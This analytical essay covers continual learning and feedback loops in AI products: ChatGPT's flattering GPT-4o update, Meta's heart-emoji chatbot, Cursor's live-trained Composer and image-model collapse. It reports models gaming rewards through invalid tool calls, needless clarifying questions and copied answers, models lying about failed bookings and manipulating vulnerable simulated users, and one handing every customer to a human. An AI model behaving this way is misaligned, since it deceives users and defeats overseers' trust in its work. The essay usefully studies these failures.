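The clearest technical limit is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned earlier. Researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and there is some evidence that the problem is worse in larger language models, according to Transformer. IBM sorts the remedies into three groups: mixing old data in with the new, limiting changes to the most important weights, and adding new capacity for new skills. Low-rank adaptation, a popular technique, trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. It suits small updates but not large changes in skill. Google's Nested Learning, from November 2025, lets different parts of a network update at different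 speeds. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, thinks it may reduce forgetting but does not solve the problem.

Data poisoning, in which users deliberately supply harmful training data, is also partly a technical limit. Malicious users could easily make a model racist if it updated after every piece of feedback, according to Transformer. Filters help, but the best one in Meta's study still left three times as many errors as there would have been without trolls. It also needed several ratings from the same person before it could judge that person, so a model that learned from each message immediately would learn from new users before the filter could judge them.

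Privacy restricts training on users' conversations more through law and company policy than through technical limits. For BlenderBot, Meta obtained users' agreement, let them opt out, and tried to remove identifying details before anyone labelled the conversations or trained on them. Live learning would leave little time to remove those details.

Cost limits how often a company can rebuild a large model, but it doesn't rule out frequent small updates. xAI made Grok 4.6 by training Grok 4.5 further, so Transformer goes too far when it argues that developers have to retrain a model on everything it already learned plus the new material, which is slow and expensive. Developers can also add small sets of extra weights, each of which takes up about as much memory as a short phone video.

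The last reason, testing, is a choice, and probably a wise one. "If it worked yesterday, it should work today," Goodhart told IBM, adding that a model which kept learning might behave differently for different users. A developer could save regular copies of a constantly changing model, but would still have to find out which were safe to restore. Users' approval isn't enough to establish that, since BlenderBot got worse at handling hostile conversations even as users came to like it better overall. Developers can update a model much more often without having it learn live, as the coding tool Cursor does, and researchers have also tried nightly training.

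### Are companies wasting their best data?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) questions whether this caution is worthwhile. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he argues that AI companies throw away their most valuable data, because a model encounters organisations' real problems, and makes the mistakes that matter there, only when it is in use. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who is never allowed to take an internship. He estimates that a company uses 30–50% of its computing power to answer users, and that this work does almost nothing to improve the model.

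Patel says the companies are currently betting that reinforcement learning on millions of checkable tasks will produce a general problem-solver. He objects that a task must be repeatable as well as checkable. A thousand copies of a model can attempt the same programming problem in identical software environments, and training can then favour whatever worked, but they cannot each run the same election campaign or build the same company. Success in such fields may also take years to show, so a model would have to learn from a few real attempts, as people do.

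The main reply is that a model may not need new weights to learn a job. New employees often take six months to become useful, and a model could read six months of experience at once if its context window, the amount of text it can take in, were large enough. Nathan Lambert, a researcher quoted in Transformer, expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is less concerned with who is right because he thinks AI would transform the world even without continual learning.

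Patel doubts that context windows can grow indefinitely, and thinks compressing experience into the weights helps a model generalise. He also cites Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, who said that models may get worse when they read texts much longer than those they trained on. Patel takes this as a hint that skills learned on short tasks don't fully carry over to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it.

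The main companies' policies let them train on many consumer chats, so "throwing away" is an exaggeration for those. It is closer to the truth for business customers, whose data OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on by default. These customers have the inside knowledge that Patel most wants models to learn from. Contracts and trust are the main obstacles to using it, and better algorithms would not remove them.

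Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it looks, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved satisfactorily in 2026, according to Transformer. In the company documents discussed earlier, the closest thing to an announcement of continual learning is xAI's ambiguous line about continuously refining Grok.

### Learning from what users say next

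One recent method gets around the shortage of good ratings by using ordinary conversation. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, start from the fact that a user's next message often reveals what was wrong with the last answer. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted only yes or no. The software shows the model that complaint together with the original question, and measures how probable each word of the old answer now is. The training signal for each word is

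log (probability with the complaint ÷ probability without it).

Suppose the probability of a word falls from 0.5 to 0.1 when the user's reaction is added to the model's input. The signal is then about −1.6, and training makes that word less likely in similar situations. Words that become more probable get a positive signal. The model computes these signals itself, so nobody has to rate the reply. If the user changes the subject, the signal is close to zero and the model hardly changes.

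Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small open models on chatbot answers and users' reactions to them, taken from 14,000 logged conversations that other researchers had selected because they contained feedback. Most of the gains were modest. Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, went from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions. With randomly chosen conversations, it reached 84.5% but got slightly worse at hard mathematics and coding prompts. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, improved a lot on one test of general helpfulness, from 37.9% to 46.1%. When the team instead trained it only to imitate the logged answers, which came from older OpenAI models, its score on that test fell from 37.9% to 18.9%.

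Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested live updates with simulated users, because the effects of learning during use could not be measured from the logged conversations. After 50 exchanges with a user who liked short, casual answers, the updated model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons. When the simulated user's tastes reversed after 250 exchanges, the model's style quickly reversed too. A malicious user could presumably steer the model just as fast, and the researchers warn that the method cannot by itself distinguish helpful feedback from an attack.

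## Two live products shaped by users' reactions: ChatGPT and Cursor

ChatGPT and the coding tool Cursor have both used models trained on users' reactions. OpenAI described this training in its account of an April 2025 update that went wrong. In March 2026, Cursor described a model that gets a new checkpoint as often as every five hours, which is probably the closest thing to a continuous loop that any company has documented in detail.

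### ChatGPT's flattering update

In March 2025, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, was getting emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe these emails in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that included interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI was then working on its next update to GPT-4o.

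Engineers made many candidate models with slightly different training recipes, then kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. When they tested these on some users, the users preferred the answers from a candidate that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it every day.

HH's training included the new reward for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and the other changes in the update weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. A made-up example shows how an extra reward can do that. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66 if ratings count for 20% of the total, but the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65 if they count for 50%.

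Training on ratings may not have been as new as it seemed to Willison. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as part of how the company normally teaches models to behave. But OpenAI may have used the ratings differently before.

HH did well in automatic tests and with users. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had doubts because HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees told the Times that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI gave a milder account, saying that some testers thought the model "felt" slightly off but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The company had no release test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI went ahead with the release because the users who had tried the model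 liked it.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users complained almost at once. When one of them mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI monitored the reaction over the weekend and changed the system prompt late on Sunday, which reduced the flattery without retraining. On Monday it began restoring an earlier checkpoint, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable during the switch.

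OpenAI then promised to treat problems with personality or deception as reasons to block a launch, even when users in a trial like the model. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and consider letting volunteers try some updates first.

### Why ratings can reward flattery

A thumbs-up records how a user felt about an answer when they read it, not whether the advice turned out to be good. Before the GPT-4o episode, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) had shown in simulation that training on user feedback could lead a model to manipulate and deceive users.

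The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and simulated the users with other models. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest version, labelled the ones that the simulated users especially liked or disliked, and trained on those labels. In one scenario, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking software failed without the user seeing it. Users reacted badly when told about the error, so the model learned to lie and say the booking had gone through. In another scenario, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued.

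Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the simulated users easy to exploit. The model learned to recognise those users from hints in their background and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not change. OpenAI's automatic tests might therefore have missed a similar problem even if they had checked for sycophancy.

Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Adding safety examples improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, this filtering stopped the lies, but the model being trained learned to talk users out of booking instead.

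These results are evidence that drift can build up over several rounds of training on ratings. The same drift appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion weights, so it was not specific to Llama. The results are weaker evidence of how fast drift would happen in practice, since the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour and concede that one of their four scenarios was unrealistic. They also stopped training when the reward levelled off.

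Meta has since published evidence from real users in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages would get a heart emoji. They chose hearts because people who gave them were more likely to keep using the product. They trained three versions of the chatbot, varying only how much weight training gave to the predicted hearts, and tried each on at least a million prompts from users.

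| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so the 28% increase was from about 1 to 1.28 per thousand messages. The chatbot became more cheerful but also learned a reward hack. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and the model trained with the highest weight on hearts started ending conversations for no reason. It said "bye" repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Han and colleagues found no simple fix other than giving hearts a lower weight, which is easy to do if people notice the problem.

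Most earlier evidence is observational, according to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), so it is still unclear whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or both make flattery worse. The paper proposes changing the training method so that a model cannot end up agreeing with users more than it did before that training.

### Was the April update part of a loop?

The GPT-4o update completed at least one cycle of a feedback loop. To count as runaway drift, the effect would also have to grow from one version to the next.

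There is some evidence that it did. OpenAI restored GG, its update from late March, which was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering and annoying. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because GG had improved at mathematics, science and coding. Keeping old checkpoints therefore only partly protects against drift, because a developer may not want to go back far enough to remove bad behavior that appeared alongside useful new abilities.

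The way OpenAI chose updates could be a simpler explanation for two flattering ones in a row. OpenAI had come to judge updates partly by how many people returned to ChatGPT each day or week, and people return to a chatbot that flatters them. Choosing the most popular candidate each time would favor flattering versions even if no version learned from the one before. If the ratings reward was new in April, it can't explain why GG was flattering. OpenAI has not published the data that would show which explanation is right, such as how much of HH's feedback came from conversations with GG.

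I think the simpler explanation, which does not require an automatic loop, more likely accounts for most of the drift.

People chose the measure of success and approved both releases. They also reversed the trend in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusions. But the commercial pressure remained. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, warned staff that the safer model was not connecting with users and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

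Drift can be serious without becoming a runaway loop. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases do not establish that the updates that made ChatGPT more flattering caused the crises, but they show why even a few months of drift can matter.

A longer series of updates would be better evidence than two. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight of them to the public, and seven of those increased engagement in week-long trials. The largest gains were 8.8% in how widely people used the characters and 19.4% in how deeply they engaged. Over the project, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%.

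Meta deliberately limited the influence of users' reactions, which were noisy even after heavy filtering. The main reward came from trained annotators. Nie and colleagues tried five kinds of reaction and kept two, thumbs-ups and whether the user continued the conversation, which they used only to select training examples. They also filtered the comparisons so that the reward model wouldn't simply learn to prefer long replies or emojis. This is reasonably good evidence that a product can go through many rounds of training on its own conversations without its quality collapsing. It is weaker evidence that such a product will avoid flattery, since a flattering character could score very well on engagement.

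### Cursor's first live-trained model

Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025), Tab handled over 400 million requests a day in September 2025, and Cursor retrained it throughout the day using the suggestions that users accepted and rejected. Jain calls this approach unusual.

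The reward has to teach the model when to stay silent as well as what to suggest. Jain gives a simplified version in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so a model that maximises its reward will make no suggestion when *p* is lower. Cursor's real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether it leads to others.

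The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and the share that users accepted was 28% higher. If it had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, the total number accepted rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the benefit came from leaving out suggestions that people didn't want, which helps users concentrate but is very different from a model making itself more intelligent.

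### A new Composer every five hours

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor applied the same approach to Composer. This agent has a much larger job, which is to read and edit a programmer's files and run commands.

Each cycle starts with software in the editor that records how users respond to the current checkpoint. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions and turns the responses into rewards. It then uses the rewards to adjust all of the model's weights, which produces a new checkpoint. Automatic tests check that the new checkpoint isn't significantly worse than the old one. They include CursorBench, a set of tasks taken from Cursor engineers' own work. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint and starts collecting data from it. Each cycle takes about five hours, so Composer can change several times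 in a day.

The main reason for this speed is technical. Reinforcement learning needs to know how people respond to what the model does now. In Tab's training method, each update follows the average of

(reward) × (the change in weights that would make that action more likely).

The average points in the right direction only if the actions came from the model that Cursor is updating. Researchers call such data "on-policy". After an update the model acts differently, so users' reactions to the previous version are slightly out of date.

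Suppose users prefer shorter explanations than Composer gives, and training shortens them. If Cursor kept training on the old data, which contains no complaints about explanations being too short, it could easily make them too short. Data from the new checkpoint would include those complaints. Jackson and colleagues give this risk of overshooting as a reason to keep the data fresh. A faster loop can therefore be more stable than a slow one, as long as the reward reflects what users want. Mathematicians have studied the general conditions under which retraining settles down.

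Cursor tested the approach on Composer 1.5 by comparing versions among users who let Cursor choose their model. Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%. These gains are useful but small for such an elaborate system. Jackson and colleagues do not say how many cycles produced them, so we can't tell whether later cycles kept adding more than earlier ones, as runaway improvement would require.

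### How Composer gamed its reward

Composer learned at least two ways to get a better reward without doing better work.

The first involved tool calls, the instructions by which Composer reads a file or runs a command. Cursor originally threw out any example that contained an invalid tool call, so a failed task with an invalid call never received a negative reward. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

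The second was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and Composer was not penalised for code it had not written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Some of these questions were worth asking, so the habit could look like good behaviour.

With made-up rewards of 1 for a good edit, −1 for a bad edit and 0 for a question, asking would have a higher expected reward than editing whenever the chance of a good edit was below 50%. The habit of asking would spread to all the difficult tasks and then stop. In Cursor's case it kept spreading, because, according to Jackson and colleagues, an unspecified quirk in the reward function meant the incentive to ask never reversed. The share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply if they had not intervened. Staff noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward,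 which stabilised the rate of editing.

This is the clearest published example of runaway drift starting in a live product. Each new checkpoint supplied the data for the next, and the behaviour kept moving in one direction until people intervened. Tab's reward also gives 0 for doing nothing, but Cursor had worked out in advance where that incentive should reverse.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but is also more likely to be caught. Real users trying to get something done will object if the model cheats, so each hack works like a bug report. The argument is partly convincing for programming, where bad code often fails in front of the user. It is much less convincing for flattery, which users in OpenAI's trial liked, or for a false booking confirmation that the user cannot check. Even at Cursor, staff found the excessive questions by watching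 a chart of editing rates.

Hacks also occur outside live training. Composer 2 learned mainly from simulated coding sessions, and the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes staff adding new rewards when they saw odd habits, such as writing long trains of thought in code comments. In training for the next version, the model had to rebuild features that Cursor had deleted from existing programs. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, it sometimes recovered the answer from leftover files instead. Cursor caught this with AI agents used for monitoring.

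Cursor built Composer 2 and 2.5 from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot, so the changes that live training had made to Composer 1.5's weights did not carry over. This also limited how far the live loop could build on itself. Cursor may have applied what it learned from the earlier training to its data and reward design, but most of the new models' ability came from Moonshot's pre-training and Cursor's own further training.

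### ChatGPT and Composer compared

| | ChatGPT: GPT-4o, April 2025 | Cursor: Composer, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time between updates | About ten weeks on average | As little as five hours |
| Tasks | Almost anything | Programming |
| Users' reactions | Thumbs up or down, as one reward among several | Behaviour while programming |
| Checks before release | Automatic tests, staff trials and a trial on some users | Automatic tests |
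| People's role | Approved the launch and ordered the rollback | Monitored behaviour and corrected the reward |
| Main failure | Flattery | Broken tool calls and needless questions |

Composer comes much closer to a closed loop. Jackson and colleagues do not mention anyone approving individual checkpoints, and staff would struggle to examine one carefully every five hours. People still designed the rewards and the tests, and both hacks persisted until they changed the reward. A fault that the automatic tests miss could reach Cursor's users within hours, and so could a correction.

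The range of tasks probably matters more than speed. Cursor can check whether an edit stays in the code, which is a fairly good sign that it was useful. OpenAI has no equivalent check for a conversation about somebody's marriage or business plan. I would worry more about a five-hour retraining cycle based on thumbs-ups in ChatGPT than about Cursor's.

ChatGPT also had hundreds of millions of users, so a mistake there affected far more people.

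Both companies chose what to publish. OpenAI's account is fairly credible where the company admits mistakes, and the Times interviews confirm much of it. Cursor was promoting its own product when it published its figures, and no outsider has checked them. The two cases can establish that ratings can make a major chatbot worse despite several layers of testing, and that a company can retrain a commercial model several times a day. We can't infer from them how often live training goes wrong, because companies that tried it and failed have little reason to write about it.

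An outside team tried to reproduce Tab's method. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that training raised a small model's code-completion score from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, higher than the score of a model in the same family with about 20 times as many weights. The team did not have enough real users, so another AI model judged the answers. That judge supplied both the training reward and the final score, so some of the gain may come from the small model learning what that judge scores highly.

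### Who else does this in late 2026?

It is unclear whether Cursor still runs the five-hour cycle. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August (Cursor, 2026), and the product became Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Neither the announcement of Composer 2.5 nor Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* mentions live training. The Grok 4.6 post describes a slower feedback loop, in which Grok 4.5 rewrote the example answers for its successor and other models filtered out the bad ones.

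Most comparable products seem to update less often. GitHub has improved the model that suggests edits in Copilot through a series of separate releases. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a more frequently updated model, which suggests searches on the home page of the Chinese shopping site Taobao and learns every day from which suggestions people click. In a live trial, the daily updates increased the click rate. The model's task is even narrower than Tab's, and a click is a poor guide to whether the shopper found anything worth buying.

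The retraining loop in *CARE* is slower than Composer's but better documented. The food-delivery service Keeta, part of the Chinese company Meituan, retrained its customer-service agent five times on the agent's own failures. The share of conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4, the model the agent was meant to replace. User satisfaction with the agent started 4.6 percentage points below GPT-5.4's and ended 1.7 points above it.

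Keeta treats a customer's displeasure only as a possible sign that the agent made a mistake. A stronger outside model examines each suspected failure, determines whether the agent or another part of the system caused it, and prepares a correction. The agent then learns from its own answer at the point where it first went wrong. In simulated tests, the software checks whether a refund or cancellation actually happened, so the agent can't pass just by claiming it did. A new version must score at least as well as the current one, do well in a live comparison with GPT-5.4, and get a person's approval.

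When the team trained the agent with a common method based on pairs of better and worse answers, it learned to hand customers over to a human immediately and passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases. With the method Keeta adopted, the agent passed 94.1%. Handing over every difficult customer is much like Composer's asking needless questions, but here the developers found the problem in a simulation, before it affected any customers.

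## How image generators are updated, and what training on generated images does

Midjourney asks its users to rank pictures and uses their choices to improve the next version of its image generator. The same kind of feedback loop contributed to ChatGPT flattering its users. For image generators, the risk is that with each version the pictures become a little prettier and more alike.

### Training on captions, then on preferences

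Most image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. The training software adds random noise to a captioned picture, has the model predict that noise from the noisy picture and the caption, and then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error. After training on a huge number of pictures with different amounts of noise, the model can start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until it produces a picture that fits the caption.

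A model trained only this way imitates its data, including the ugly parts. Developers therefore train it further on people's ratings of pictures or choices between them, often with a reward model, as they do with chatbots.

### What developers disclose about updates

In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), filed under the EU's AI Act, Midjourney ticked "Yes" for training on users' interactions with its models and for training on synthetic text and images. It said that "internal models" may have made the synthetic data, but did not name them. Midjourney's *AB2013 Documentation* (2026), published to comply with a Californian law, lists human ratings and preferences among the training data. In December 2025, before these disclosures, the *Midjourney Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades AI developers, gave the company 0 for explaining how it acquired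 its data.

Midjourney's announcements describe how it uses people's ratings of pictures to improve its models. Users took part in "rating parties" before the release of V8, an entirely new model. V8.1 followed on 30 April 2026 and later replaced V7 as the default. In *V8.1 Updates*, the company asked people to keep ranking pictures and told them that their ratings were helping to improve V8.2. In *Version 8.2*, it thanked them for making the new model possible. This completed one cycle of a feedback loop, and the company decided when to release the result.

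Midjourney also states in its EU filing that its model is "continuously trained" and, in the same sentence, that further fine-tuning may come out in new versions. The phrase therefore does not necessarily mean that a model changes while people use it. Users can still select older versions by number.

A model can change without getting a new version number, though. Midjourney improved V8.1's sharpness after launch without renaming it. It also updated its V8.2 editing model two days after releasing it on 27 August, according to Releasebot's *Midjourney Release Notes* (2026), and did not say whether the update involved new weights. The EU filing does not reliably show such changes. It gives March 2026 as the latest date for training data, but users were still supplying ratings for V8.2 after V8.1 came out at the end of April.

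OpenAI discloses less. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* covers two models released in September 2026, about five months after the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026). The models' training data included information that users, trainers and researchers "provide or generate", a phrase broad enough to cover pictures made with ChatGPT. The card does not mention ratings or synthetic data.

It did test the new models against the old one, Images 2.0, using prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. Such pictures got past all the safeguards for 1.09% of prompts with one new model and 1.41% with the other, compared with 1.64% with Images 2.0. The differences were small enough to be due to chance.

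OpenAI also considered whether its image models could help AI improve itself, and found no evidence of meaningful risk because the models cannot write and run code. That is a good reason to worry less about runaway improvement in image generators than about drift.

Google's disclosures are hard to apply to image generators. Google offers developers its Nano Banana 2 image model under a fixed name, gemini-3.1-flash-image, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Nano Banana 2)*. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) states that later models in the Gemini 3 Pro family build on Gemini 3 Pro. In a separate filing for its open model Gemma 4, Google reports that it trains AI models on data from its products, such as chats with the Gemini app. It does not seem to have disclosed whether that data includes people's ratings of images, or how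 much generated material it used to train its image models.

A company can evidently train on the output of models without training on its users' data. In its filing for Firefly Image Model 5, Adobe answered "No" to both questions about user data but "Yes" to synthetic data. Adobe also says elsewhere that it has never trained Firefly on customers' content.

Stable Diffusion's weights are public, so anyone can retrain a copy privately. It learned from LAION-5B, an enormous collection of pictures from the web. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) found that LAION-5B contained pictures from at least four earlier generators, including OpenAI's DALL-E. They also cite a 2023 blog post about fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on its own outputs in an "infinite loop". Neither case involved the model retraining itself.

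### How generated material gets back into training

Captions are the least direct route. The text beside a picture on the web often describes it badly, so in 2023 OpenAI trained DALL-E 3 largely on captions written by another model. The pictures could still be real. If the captioning model rarely mentioned the direction of the light, the generator would have few examples from which to learn to follow instructions about it. This fault would build up only if later captioning models were trained on the output of earlier ones. Some of Midjourney's synthetic text may also be captions, although the company does not describe it.

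Users' choices in one company's product can influence another company's models. Midjourney shows four candidates for a prompt, and the user can ask for a larger version of a favourite. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* that a public dataset called JourneyDB contains pictures that users enlarged this way. A model trained on JourneyDB therefore picks up the preferences of Midjourney's users, even if its developer has none of Midjourney's rating data.

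That taste can belong to a small group. Another collection, LAION-Aesthetics, includes generated pictures that a reward model selected. The reward model was trained on ratings by people mostly from rich Western countries, according to the documentation that Ferbach and colleagues cite.

Generated pictures also get back into training when people post them online and a crawler collects them. Developers could filter many of them out. OpenAI now adds Google's invisible SynthID watermark to its pictures, and Google DeepMind uses it for Nano Banana 2, so one detector could recognise both. In its filing, Midjourney lists removing duplicates and low-quality pictures, but not removing generated ones. But Alemohammad and colleagues warn that training on watermarked pictures might amplify the watermark's hidden pattern.

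### What happened when models trained on generated pictures

The best-known experiments on training with generated images are in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, which Alemohammad and colleagues first posted in July 2023. MAD is short for "model autophagy disorder", a play on mad cow disease, and refers to a sequence of models whose pictures get progressively further from real ones. The team trained each model from scratch and compared three loops.

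| Loop | Training data for each new model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fully synthetic | Only pictures from earlier models | Quality or variety falls, often both |
| Synthetic augmentation | The same real pictures every time, plus generated ones | The same decline, but slower |
| Fresh data | New real pictures every time, plus generated ones | Can settle at a steady level |

The main experiments used two fairly small models. StyleGAN2, an older kind of generator, was trained on photographs of faces from the FFHQ dataset, and a diffusion model was trained on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The team measured quality by how realistic the pictures were, and variety by how much of the range of real pictures the model could still produce. They also measured the overall distance between generated and real pictures.

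In the fully synthetic loop, StyleGAN2 had a slight tendency to put a cross-hatched pattern on faces. Each new model learned the pattern from the previous model's pictures and exaggerated it, and the damage was obvious within five generations. The diffusion model's digits were illegible by the tenth generation. Each model trains on only a limited sample of the previous model's pictures, so small errors accumulate and rare kinds of picture disappear.

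Commercial products do not sample at random, however. They usually have a setting that favours typical, good-looking pictures over unusual ones. Alemohammad and colleagues represented this with a number, λ, which is 1 when there is no such preference and 0 when the model produces only its most typical pictures. In a diffusion model,

λ = 1 ÷ (1 + *w*),

where *w* is the strength of the setting. A strength of 1 gives a λ of 0.5. At that value the digits stayed legible, but variety fell faster than before, until the model had roughly one way of writing each digit. Faces with a λ of 0.7 also kept their quality and lost variety. A developer who checked only whether each picture looked good would have missed the problem.

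Favouring good pictures does not always protect quality either. In *When AI Eats Itself* (2024), a StyleGAN model trained on photographs of cats lost both quality and variety, even with the same setting of 0.7.

Real pictures helped, but it mattered whether they were new. In the synthetic augmentation loop, quality and variety still fell even though the team kept all the real faces in the training data while adding a growing pool of generated ones. In the fresh data loop, each diffusion model trained on 2,000 new real images of digits and 2,000 generated ones. The results settled at the same level whether the first model started with 2,000 or 3,000 real images.

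A modest amount of synthetic data could even improve the results, because it passed on information from real pictures that earlier models had been trained on. The team found this in simulations of a much simpler model, which fitted bell curves to numbers. Beyond a certain amount, synthetic data did harm. The proportion that could be used without harm fell as the supply of real data grew, and also fell if each generation of the model favoured typical outputs.

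Of the three loops, the fresh data loop is closest to what companies do. Midjourney, for example, has been crawling the web since 2023 and still collects data. *When AI Eats Itself* acknowledges that a fully synthetic loop is "not typical in real-world applications". The experiments cannot show what proportion of generated images would harm a commercial model, because Midjourney trains on more than a billion images and the diffusion experiment used a few thousand images of digits per generation.

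A decline in quality that levels off would rule out runaway drift, but it would still leave a company with a worse product. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) distinguishes between mitigating the decline, so that models get worse and then level off, and preventing it, so that they never fall below the first generation. It found no published method that had fully prevented the decline in a closed loop without outside information, such as a separate check on which pictures to keep.

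The most worrying recent result comes from Bohacek and Farid's *Nepotistically Trained Generative Image Models Collapse*, presented at a 2025 workshop. They retrained image generators on the generators' own pictures, and even small amounts of these pictures severely distorted the output. The distortion spread to prompts that were not in the retraining data, and further training on real pictures did not fully repair it. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that modest amounts of synthetic data can help, though that finding came from simulations of a far simpler model trained from scratch each time. A developer who noticed the damage could still restore an earlier checkpoint.

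### What users' choices do to variety

Ferbach and colleagues studied a loop in which people select the pictures that the next model learns from. They assume each picture has an appeal score, *a*, and that a user picks a picture with probability equal to its score divided by the candidates' total score. If two pictures have scores of 2 and 1, users pick the first one two times out of three.

Suppose the next model learns only from the pictures that users picked, and learns perfectly. With a very large number of candidates each time, the update rule is

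new share of a picture = old share × (*a* ÷ *A*),

where *A* is the average appeal of everything the current model makes. Pictures with above-average appeal become more common and the rest become rarer.

Suppose a model draws half its pictures in a glossy style with an appeal of 2 and half in a plain style with an appeal of 1. The average appeal is 1.5, so the glossy share rises from 50% to 50% × 2 ÷ 1.5, or 67%, in one round. The odds of a glossy picture double each round, from 1:1 to 32:1 after five rounds, which is a share of about 97%. The table also shows the same preference applied to four candidates, the number Midjourney shows, and to a loop in which half the training data is real pictures, split equally between the two styles.

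| Round | Glossy share, many candidates | Four candidates | Many candidates, half real pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 63% | 58% |
| 2 | 80% | 74% | 62% |
| 3 | 89% | 83% | 63% |
| 4 | 94% | 89% | 64% |
| 5 | 97% | 94% | 64% |

In this example, the plain style nearly vanishes even though nobody dislikes it and users pick a plain picture over a glossy one a third of the time. Limiting the choice to four candidates slows this a little. Real pictures make a much bigger difference because they bring the plain style back every round. If half the pictures are real, the glossy share never goes much above 64%, and if only a tenth are real, it settles at about 91%.

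Whether this counts as runaway drift depends on how common the glossy style is at the start. In the first column, each round adds less than the one before, because there is less left to choose between. But if the glossy style starts at 1% of pictures, its share nearly doubles every round at first and reaches 24% after five rounds, so the drift speeds up before it slows down.

Under these assumptions, the loop cannot produce runaway improvement. Ferbach and colleagues prove that it converges on the most appealing pictures the first model could already make. Selection makes the model produce those pictures more often but doesn't give it new abilities.

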